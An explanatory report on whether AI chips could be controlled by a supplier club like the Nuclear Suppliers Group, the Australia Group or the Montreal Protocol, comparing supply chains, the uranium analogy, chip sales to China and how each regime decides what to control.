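# How AI chips differ from nuclear materials, CFCs and chemical precursors as goods for a supplier club to control

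## The three supplier clubs and the AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) requires. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and nearly every advanced AI system runs on them. Only a few firms, in a handful of countries, can make them. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed a supplier club, which is a small group of producing countries that agree on common rules for selling a good to everyone else.

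Proposals for a chip club usually draw on three precedents. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has coordinated export controls on nuclear materials and equipment since the 1970s. The Australia Group has done the same since 1985 for precursors, the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, and later added biological items. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited and then phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related substances that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to end production of a good, whereas the NSG and the Australia Group are informal arrangements to license exports of goods that their members intend to keep selling.

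### Why few suppliers make a club possible

One government's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can buy from another country. During Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, Australia and 14 other countries had controls on chemicals that could be used in weapons. But according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Address to Australia Group Plenary*, Saddam Hussein kept buying by exploiting small differences between their lists. A supplier club closes such gaps by having its members agree on one list and one set of conditions, which each member then writes into its own law.

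The number of suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one willing seller. If each supplying country refuses a given buyer 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then three suppliers will all refuse in about 86 per cent of cases (0.95³), and forty will all refuse in about 13 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments watch one another and the purpose of a club is to make them decide together. Still, each extra supplier adds another government to persuade and another industry that could lose sales.

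Small numbers also make the first meeting easier. In *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the NSG based largely on British archives, Stewart (2025) found that the US State Department kept its first list of nuclear invitees short because it wanted to include the main suppliers of the day and have the best chance of agreement.

A supplier club needs more than concentrated supply. Buyers must also be unable to make the good at home, at least for some years, and unable to manage with a substitute. The main suppliers must be in countries whose governments will join, because even a firm with a world monopoly is of little use to a club if its government stays outside.

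To buyers, a club of sellers can look much like a cartel, and Stewart reports that several nuclear suppliers worried about looking like one in the 1970s. The usual defence is that a cartel restricts output to raise the price, whereas a supplier club sets conditions on sales without limiting the quantity. That defence fits the NSG and the Australia Group but not the Montreal Protocol, whose parties cut output on purpose.

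### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NSG controls exports of uranium and plutonium, reactors, the plants that enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and the equipment inside them. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive core of a bomb. India showed this on 18 May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device that drew on Canadian and US technology. Stewart recounts that Canada had supplied India with a research reactor without requiring international inspections, partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants.

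The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, when seven governments met in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Fifteen governments backed the guidelines it published in 1978, and 48 take part today. The group describes its rules in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The guidelines are not legally binding. Members adopt them by consensus, apply them through national legislation, and decide their own licence applications. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget.

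Its rules rest on two lists:

- The Trigger List covers items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The importing government must give formal assurances, protect the material against theft, and ask the exporter's consent before passing sensitive items to a third country. Since 1992 an importer without recognised nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA inspection of *all* its nuclear activities, including those that owe nothing to the import.
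- The Dual-Use List, also from 1992, covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could make a major contribution to a bomb programme. Entries are narrow and technical.

In 2004 the members added a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government stop an unlisted item that it believes is bound for a nuclear weapons programme. This is an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with the good, whatever its technical grade. The rules also have one large exception, which since 2008 has let members supply India's inspected civil facilities, although India remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement by which most states renounced nuclear weapons.

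The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that export refusals are rare and almost always apply to states with uninspected nuclear programmes. It publishes no refusal figures alongside that claim, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

### The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical precursors are more ordinary goods. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and textile dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought at least some of its precursors through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*, and this was what worried exporters most. Several countries responded with their own export controls, but these differed, so Australia proposed a meeting to align them.

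That meeting took place in Brussels in June 1985 with 15 countries and the European Commission. The members were mostly Western European, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. In a chapter for the World Trade Organization, the Australia Group's secretariat gives 15 founding countries in the text, but its table lists 17 as joining in 1985; presumably two joined after the first meeting. By June 2026 the group had 42 countries and the European Union as participants, and Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro had declared that they would follow its rules from outside (Australia Group, 2026). Brockmann (2025) notes in *The Australia Group at 40* that the group is the only one of the four multilateral export control regimes without Russia. China is not a participant either.

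The Australia Group creates no legal obligations. According to *Australia Group (AG)*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, its results depend solely on the participants' commitment and on what each of them does at home. The group's *Activities* lists 89 precursors for which every participant requires an export licence, along with chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, and agents that cause disease in people, animals or plants. Officials look at the buyer and refuse a licence only when they have a well-founded concern that the goods will end up in a weapon, so most applications serve as a record of who is buying what.

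The Australia Group predates the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993. Article I of the Convention forbids states to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VI requires them to ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors on their territory are not used for these purposes, and an annex restricts trade in chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules. An international organisation in The Hague monitors compliance. The group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* calls the Convention the principal instrument against chemical weapons and presents the group's licensing as a way for participants to meet their duties under it. All participants are parties to the Convention.

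The treaty prohibits certain acts, and the informal group works out which shipments might help someone commit them. The NSG and the NPT have much the same relationship. Each treaty gives its club an agreed purpose for the controls, which the club could not easily supply for itself. The controls are still disputed, since the CWC also protects peaceful trade in chemicals. China has put three resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology before the UN General Assembly, which Brockmann treats as part of developing states' renewed criticism of all the export control regimes.

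### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs were cheap, stable gases found in most households. They cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded foam, and factories cleaned parts with them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. They blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the cause, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

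Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. They included almost every country that produced or used substantial amounts of CFCs. The treaty is binding, but at first it required the parties only to halve CFCs over roughly a decade and to limit halons, a family of fire-fighting chemicals. The parties have since amended it five times to add substances and adjusted it six times to speed up the cuts.

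Two further rules contributed much to the treaty's success. Parties restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses markets and suppliers. And since 1990 a fund has paid the agreed extra costs of giving up the substances for developing countries, which the treaty defines as those that use less than 0.3 kilograms of them per head. Every member state of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009. Andersen and colleagues put the phase-out at 99 per cent by 2017. They are insiders (one of them worked in the Protocol's secretariat), so their explanation of why the treaty worked deserves more caution than their description of what it achieved.

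The Montreal Protocol fits the definition of a supplier club only loosely. It started among producing countries, but it never set out to sort good buyers from bad ones, because a CFC molecule does the same damage whoever releases it. A nuclear licensing officer asks who the customer is, while an official carrying out the Protocol mostly asks how many tonnes are left. Someone drafting rules for AI chips has to decide which question matters more. A club that licensed sales to particular buyers would resemble the NSG and the Australia Group. One that capped the world's total supply of chips would be closer to the Protocol, except that hardly anyone wants the supply to reach zero.

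### What an AI chip does

A laptop's central processor works through a few streams of complicated instructions very quickly, while an AI chip carries out thousands of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. That suits AI because a modern AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called *parameters*, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying inputs by those numbers. The H100, which the US company Nvidia released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres of silicon. It can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. Later chips are considerably faster.

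AI developers use such chips for training and inference. *Training* produces a model by processing an enormous body of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters a little at each step to improve its predictions. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that a developer has available or uses.

As a rule of thumb, a standard language model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations to produce one token (a fragment of text), with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

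Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This version has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training used some 31 million H100-hours, with up to 16,000 chips running at once. A single H100 would have needed about 3,500 years. Generating one token, by contrast, takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, which an H100 at full speed can do in less than a thousandth of a second.

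A single AI chip is harmless, unlike a bomb's worth of plutonium. The risk depends on how many chips a developer can bring together and for how long. Inference takes little computation per token, but a service with many millions of users needs very large numbers of chips all day. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so a seller cannot tell from an order whether the customer means to train a new model or run an existing one.

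### From design to data centre

Several industries contribute to making an AI chip, and most of them are more concentrated than any branch of the nuclear or chemical trade. The market shares below are rounded estimates for 2025 unless another date is given, and they change from quarter to quarter.

Nvidia designs chips and writes the software for programming them, but it does not manufacture them. It took between 80 and 90 per cent of open-market spending on AI chips, where its main rival is AMD. If one measures total computing power instead and includes the chips that Google and Amazon design, mainly for their own data centres, Nvidia's share is nearer 60 per cent. The difference matters little to a club, because all four companies are American. The important designer outside American reach is Huawei, in China.

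Chip factories use light to print a design onto a wafer, layer by layer, in a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that can produce and steer it. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to create the light, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct it onto the wafer. One machine costs well over 150 million dollars. ASML also leads in the older technique, which uses deep ultraviolet light, but Nikon and Canon of Japan sell competing machines. Factories also need tools to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and these come mainly from American and Japanese firms.

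The factory most likely belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chip-making in mid-2025 and had an even larger share of the most advanced work. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run comparable processes on a smaller scale. China's SMIC makes chips for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older equipment to expose the same layer several times, which costs more and produces fewer working chips per wafer. China is therefore also a supplier, though a weaker one, and anyone counting the suppliers of AI chips has to specify whether China is included.

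AI chips take up little of this factory space. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies (the bare pieces of silicon) of the H100's size. A million of these dies would need about 17,000 wafers if every die worked, and TSMC has capacity for more than 15 million wafers a year.

The silicon is useless for large models unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory supplies that data from a stack of ordinary memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through them. Three companies make practically all of it: Samsung, the American firm Micron, and SK Hynix of South Korea, which sold more than half in 2025. Chinese memory makers are trying to catch up.

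Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, so close together that data can move between them at several trillion bytes a second. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, largely in Taiwan. Packaging is a minor step for most chips, but for AI chips it has at times limited output more than printing the silicon did.

After packaging, the trade spreads across many sellers and buyers. Server makers in Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere mount the chips on boards and sell the finished machines to cloud companies, AI developers, governments, universities and resellers. A machine built with H100s commonly holds eight of them. The largest buyers, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, link tens of thousands of chips in one data centre. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not including cooling.

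Five governments have jurisdiction over nearly everything important upstream of the finished chip: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. They control different parts of the supply chain, and a country that wants to *make* advanced chips in quantity needs the lithography machines, the other tools and the memory. If three suppliers of different necessities each refuse 95 per cent of the time, again independently, the buyer obtains all three only once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). But a country that wants to *buy* finished chips can approach server makers and resellers in many places, and needs only one of them to sell. A small club can therefore control chip-making machines far more easily than chips.

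### The four goods side by side

The supplier counts in the table below are numbers of governments for the nuclear and chemical clubs and a rough number of firms for CFCs. Many of those governments are mainly buyers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that most of its participants import much of their nuclear material and equipment. The CFC figure is based on the 19 companies that, according to Andersen and colleagues, formed an industry research panel that grew out of a 1972 meeting of fluorocarbon manufacturers.

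| Good | What is controlled | How many suppliers | Main civilian use | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials and equipment | Exports of nuclear material, reactors, fuel plants and listed dual-use goods | 7 governments in 1975; 48 in the NSG now | Electricity, research, medicine | More countries with nuclear weapons |
| Chemical precursors | Exports of 89 precursors, plus chemical plant and biological items | 15 countries in 1985; 42 and the EU in the Australia Group now; many firms | Dyes, plastics, pesticides, medicines | Chemical attacks by states or terrorists |
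| CFCs | Production and use, down to a phase-out; trade with non-parties | 24 countries and the European Commission signed in 1987; about 19 firms in the industry panel | Refrigeration, aerosols, foam, solvents | Loss of the ozone layer, with more skin cancer and crop damage |
| AI chips | No dedicated club yet; the candidates are finished chips, high-bandwidth memory and chip-making machines | 1 maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, 1 dominant factory owner, 3 memory makers, a few designers; a weaker parallel chain in China | Training and running AI models for business, science and consumers | Less settled: military advantage, cyberattacks, help with weapons, loss of control over AI systems |

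## How to test a lesson drawn from another technology

Whether a particular nuclear or chemical rule would work for AI chips depends on why it worked for the original material. Uranium is the usual comparison. Supporters of a chip club point out that chips and uranium are both hard to produce, have peaceful and dangerous uses, and come from a limited number of suppliers, while opponents list differences. These lists aren't enough to judge whether a rule would work for chips, because they don't explain why it worked before.

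### The case for treating chips like uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked which ingredient of AI a government could best control: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. They chose compute because of four properties:

- **Detectable.** Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a large building, with power and cooling to match.
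- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm is different, because anyone can copy it once it is public. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- **Concentrated.** One or a few companies dominate several steps of production.

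They rate compute "high" on all four. They rate a finished model "low" for detectability and quantifiability and "medium" for excludability. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they qualify the one for compute's detectability. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an observer who finds one still does not know which models run there.

An appendix to the paper compares chips with uranium. Mining yields yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which a plant enriches to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Similarly, factories make chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Chips might even be easier to control, because some steps in their supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear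 Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

That count slightly overstates how concentrated chip production is by comparison, because it sets the makers of a whole product against the step in the chip supply chain with the fewest makers. It also shows that the NSG licenses goods with dozens of manufacturers, so concentration makes a club easier to run but cannot be the only reason one works.

Sastry and colleagues point out most of the weaknesses in the nuclear analogy themselves. Enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable AI model. Chips do not emit radiation that border officials could detect. Knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one, whereas someone who obtains a model's parameters can skip the training. Governments built the nuclear rules over decades, largely in response to crises, and ended up with a patchwork.

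They also concede that the analogy puts the chip in the wrong place. Uranium is the material that a plant processes, whereas a chip processes data. A chip therefore corresponds more closely to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. A centrifuge can go on enriching for years after the sale, just as a chip can go on computing. Nuclear suppliers can refuse nearly everyone who asks for centrifuges, since few customers have a legitimate need for them. Chip makers have legitimate customers in almost every industry, so the strictest nuclear rules, such as those for centrifuges, would be the hardest for a chip supplier club to copy.

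In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are bolder. They aim "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and also liken chips to chemical precursors. They argue that in each case governments can keep a dangerous capability from spreading by restricting its most critical input, and they cite the NSG and the Australia Group as examples of how to coordinate this. They also argue that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield, and cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between compute and scores on standard tests. But a correlation across models of very different sizes can be that high even if two developers with equal compute get quite different results.

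Hendrycks and colleagues direct these controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Directing the controls at rogue actors makes their analogy easier to defend, because a terrorist group cannot set up its own chip industry. But China already has one, and much of the public argument over chip exports is about China.

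### Objections to the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gives three reasons for rejecting the analogy.

The first objection is that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI has uses in every sector, most of them commercial. This objection is sound, and it matters mainly for the side effects of controls, since refusing to sell chips blocks many more harmless activities than refusing to sell enrichment equipment.

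The second reason is excludability. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few can obtain. According to the commentary, AI depends on nothing that suppliers can withhold as reliably. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may eventually match the leading manufacturers, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The commentary calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere.

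The objection is weaker than it looks, because it treats nuclear material as a scarce mineral. Many countries have uranium deposits, but most of them lack the industry to enrich it, and plutonium is made in reactors. Nuclear suppliers, like chip suppliers, therefore rely on a manufacturing barrier, and Pakistan and North Korea have both overcome it. The question for chips is how long the manufacturing barrier will last. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can gain time, and discusses how the controlling country should use it.

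The third reason is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. A chip control that halves a buyer's compute has therefore achieved something even if some chips get through, while a nuclear control that lets through enough material for one bomb has largely failed. But a gradual scale has no obvious point at which a sale becomes dangerous, so a chip club has to choose one and defend it.

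In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept one similarity: a nuclear explosion and a large AI model both require finite physical inputs that few actors have. But they consider the differences more important. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, so an exporter can supply the reactors and forbid both activities. The United States has arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries. AI's harmful uses can't be separated in this way, because a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

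The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less firm than claimed, as India's 1974 device showed. Still, an inspector can measure uranium's enrichment and compare the result with a declared limit, while nobody can tell what a calculation is for by looking at the chip.

Klyman and Piliero also object that AI development is spread across the private sector. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. But these developers are buyers of chips, and a supplier club acts on the sellers. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments could use compute to control who builds the most advanced models. They have doubts about what happens afterwards, when a model can spread as software, and their main recommendation is to agree on limits to states' behaviour.

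### Amodei, Huang and chip sales to China

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Washington was then moving to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. Later that month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that the United States should sell no chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He likened such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

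In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the remark to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then offered his own, milder comparison, between compute and enriched uranium, which Huang called "lousy" and "illogical". NDTV's *'Lunacy'* (2026) merged the two replies, which made it look as if Huang had aimed all three words at Amodei.

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Huang complained in 2025 that a Chinese AI market worth 50 billion dollars was "effectively closed" to American industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Anthropic sells access to its models and competes with Chinese developers, who would have more compute if they could buy more from Nvidia. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, accuses the leading AI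 companies of wanting protection from competition. Yet Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic (Semafor, *Anthropic*, 2026), so Amodei was criticising the business of one of his backers.

Amodei's comparison of chips to nuclear weapons is the weakest form of the analogy, because a nuclear weapon is a finished product made for destruction and a chip is an input with many uses. But his argument does not depend on the comparison. He claims that chips and chip-making tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that those years are likely to be decisive.

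Huang disputes the second claim. "It's a chip that they can make themselves," he told Patel. He said Huawei had shipped millions of chips and China has enough cheap energy to make up for lower quality by running more of them. Patel answered that Huawei's chip had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and asked why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's products if their own were good enough. Huang replied that Nvidia's were better, but that customers who can't get a better chip take the only one available.

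Both can be right, because a substitute can exist and still be worse, more expensive and in short supply. Export policy should depend on how much compute China would lose without Nvidia, and for how many years. Estimates of Huawei's output would help to measure that loss, unlike comparisons with uranium.

By the end of the year, the two men disagreed less in principle than their rhetoric suggested. In prepared remarks to Congress on 1 December, Huang accepted that "national security must set the boundaries" on exports but still opposed a blanket ban, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. In August, Nvidia had disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, The Korea Times reports. A supplier club has little leverage over buyers whose government prefers them to buy domestic products.

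### What an analogy can do

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, and found that many use the analogy in ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

Some writers borrow vocabulary from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction" to describe rivals who could each disable the other's AI projects. Others draw a warning from that history. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A chip club led by the United States could meet the same suspicion. The plan also makes it easier to propose ambitious rules for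 AI, because it shows that governments have seriously discussed such a radical measure before.

Hatz selected works that explicitly derive lessons from the nuclear case and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with that history. Her review therefore shows how researchers use the analogy, but not how often their lessons are correct. She also passes on the caution that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can rerun it without a given treaty or export rule to see what difference it made.

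A loose resemblance between AI chips and another technology is enough to borrow a warning or a useful term. Copying a rule requires a much closer resemblance, and the designer of a chip club will mostly want to copy rules.

### A four-step test

The following test applies to any claim that a rule for chips will work because a similar rule worked for another good.

1. **Name the mechanism that worked.** "The Australia Group succeeded" is too vague to test. "Common lists stop a buyer from shopping around for the laxest seller" is specific enough, and Iraq's purchases in the early 1980s show what happened without common lists.
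2. **Name the condition it relied on.** Common lists help only if the buyer cannot get enough of the good from sellers outside the club.
3. **Check whether chips meet that condition.** The answer may differ by product, by buyer and over time. Club members might be able to deny advanced lithography machines to almost everyone, yet be unable to deny China all AI chips.
4. **If chips fail the check, ask whether another mechanism can supply what is missing.** If none can, drop the lesson. If one can, the proposal has to include its cost and its own ways of failing.

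Most of the arguments above stop at the third step. Critics and supporters each pick one condition and reject or accept the whole comparison based on whether chips meet it.

### A worked example: detection by radiation

Nuclear officials use radiation both to find hidden material and to verify declared material. At ports, detectors pick up gamma rays and neutrons from unopened containers as they pass. At declared plants, inspectors measure radiation to check the operator's records. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, and their intensity indicates how enriched a sample is.

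Radiation detection at borders relies on the material constantly giving off a distinctive signal, whether or not the owner cooperates. Even uranium meets this condition imperfectly, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and a few millimetres of lead absorb nearly all of its gamma rays. Anyone who assumes that border detectors reliably catch smuggled uranium is too optimistic.

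Chips fail the condition in transit and in small installations, but meet it when enough of them run in one place. A chip in a box gives off no signal. A customs officer with an X-ray scanner sees electronics, and has to read labels and documents to find out which kind. Chips in use draw power and produce heat. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a machine with eight H100s. At that rate, 20,000 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide, while 1,000 chips draw about 1.3 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district.

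Hendrycks and colleagues propose several other mechanisms that could also help, including licences that name each chip's recipient, a duty to report resales, and visits to check that chips are at their recorded locations. They also suggest that chips could report their own location by exchanging signals with several computers at known places. The delays would show roughly where each chip was. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signal within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away. Delays on real networks are longer and less regular, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough in most cases to identify the country. They think manufacturers could add this feature through firmware, the basic software built into a chip, without redesigning the hardware.

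Licences and inspections can replace radiation as a way to verify a declared stock of chips, but they do not help a port official find an undeclared one. Location reports work only if the chip has power, a connection and untampered firmware. A smuggled chip would stop reporting, but so would a broken or stored one, and someone would have to investigate each case. Chips could also be set to stop working unless their location is regularly verified. That would make them less useful to a smuggler, but an honest customer with a faulty connection could lose the use of a data centre.

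The lesson about keeping and checking accounts of the stock therefore carries over to chips. Searching cargo for a telltale signal would not work for them, so a chip club that wants to intercept shipments will have to rely on export records, customs documents and intelligence.

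## Deciding what to control when one chip serves many uses

The members of a supplier club must first agree on which shipments to forbid. The Montreal Protocol's parties could largely skip this step because CFCs did the same damage whether they escaped from a refrigerator or a spray can. They counted tonnes of each substance, weighted by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of halon 1301 counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. They left out CFCs that factories use up as a raw material, because those never reach the air. Nuclear and chemical suppliers wanted most of their trade to continue, so they had to pick out the dangerous part.

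### Enrichment levels

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, loosely called reactor-grade, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent, called weapons-grade. The IAEA classes uranium at or above 20 per cent as highly enriched, meaning that a state could in principle use it in a weapon without enriching it further. A bomb made with 20 per cent uranium would, however, be impractically heavy.

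The 20 per cent line is a convention, and a plant does most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons-grade before reaching it. The early stages take the most effort because that is when the plant has to remove the most uranium-238. A plant that starts with natural uranium and discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235 has done about two-thirds of the work towards weapons-grade by the time it reaches 4 per cent, and about nine-tenths by 20 per cent.

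An inspector can infer something about an owner's plans from how highly its uranium is enriched, because ordinary customers have little reason to go above 5 per cent. When Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021, Western governments were alarmed partly because no Iranian power station needed such fuel. Some research reactors and naval reactors do use highly enriched uranium, but there are few enough of these reactors for governments to handle each one individually.

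### Chemical schedules and the general-purpose criterion

Chemicals have no equivalent of an enrichment level, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts them by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

- **Schedule 1** lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
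- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, including thiodiglycol, the mustard-gas precursor. Parties may not trade these with countries outside the Convention.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now an ingredient of plastics. Countries must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year.

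The schedules mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may examine, but the ban itself is wider. Under the *general-purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on no schedule, because cities need it to clean their water, but a barrel of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers substances that the drafters had not thought of. It already banned the use of Novichok nerve agents as weapons when an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although the parties did not add them to the schedules until the following year.

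The drawback is that somebody has to establish intent. The reference to quantities helps, since a water company holding a thousand times more chlorine than it needs is grounds for suspicion. But routine inspections cover only declared plants, and a state that wants to hide a plant's purpose will not declare the plant.

### Iraq's purchases and the dual-use list

Until 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled only nuclear material and equipment made especially for nuclear use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered how much a buyer could achieve without either. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States used in the Second World War and then abandoned, and was also working on centrifuges. It had bought machine tools, power supplies, special steel and other industrial goods from foreign companies, and much of this was not on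 any nuclear control list.

The members responded in 1992 with dual-use guidelines, whose list identifies industrial goods by their technical properties. Aluminium tubes, for instance, need a licence if they are more than 75 millimetres across and the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. An exporter can check both figures without knowing anything about the customer.

Officials can use a technical limit to decide which sales to examine, but they need other evidence to judge what the buyer intends. In 2001 Iraq tried to import thousands of aluminium tubes that met such a limit. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy thought artillery rockets more likely. Investigators who went to Iraq after the 2003 invasion agreed with the specialists.

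A buyer can also avoid a control list by ordering goods just below its thresholds. The catch-all rule of 2004 addresses this by requiring a licence for an unlisted item once the exporter's government has warned that the item may be for a nuclear weapon. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities. This rule is the closest equivalent in nuclear trade to the general-purpose criterion. It works only as well as the government's intelligence about the buyer, and exporters cannot look up in advance which sales it covers.

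### Why a chip has no grade

The enrichment test works because civilian customers mostly don't want the dangerous grade of uranium. With chips, an online shop and a military laboratory both want the fastest one they can afford, and both can use the same one. Inspecting the chip won't show which use it will serve, because software determines what it calculates.

The use of a chip can also change within minutes, because the owner of a data centre only has to load a different program. A country with reactor fuel has to run it through an enrichment plant before it can make a bomb, which takes time and may attract attention.

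Regulators have therefore looked for things they can observe that usually go along with dangerous use. The United States has tried four: chip speed, quantity, the buyer's identity and the buyer's declared purpose.

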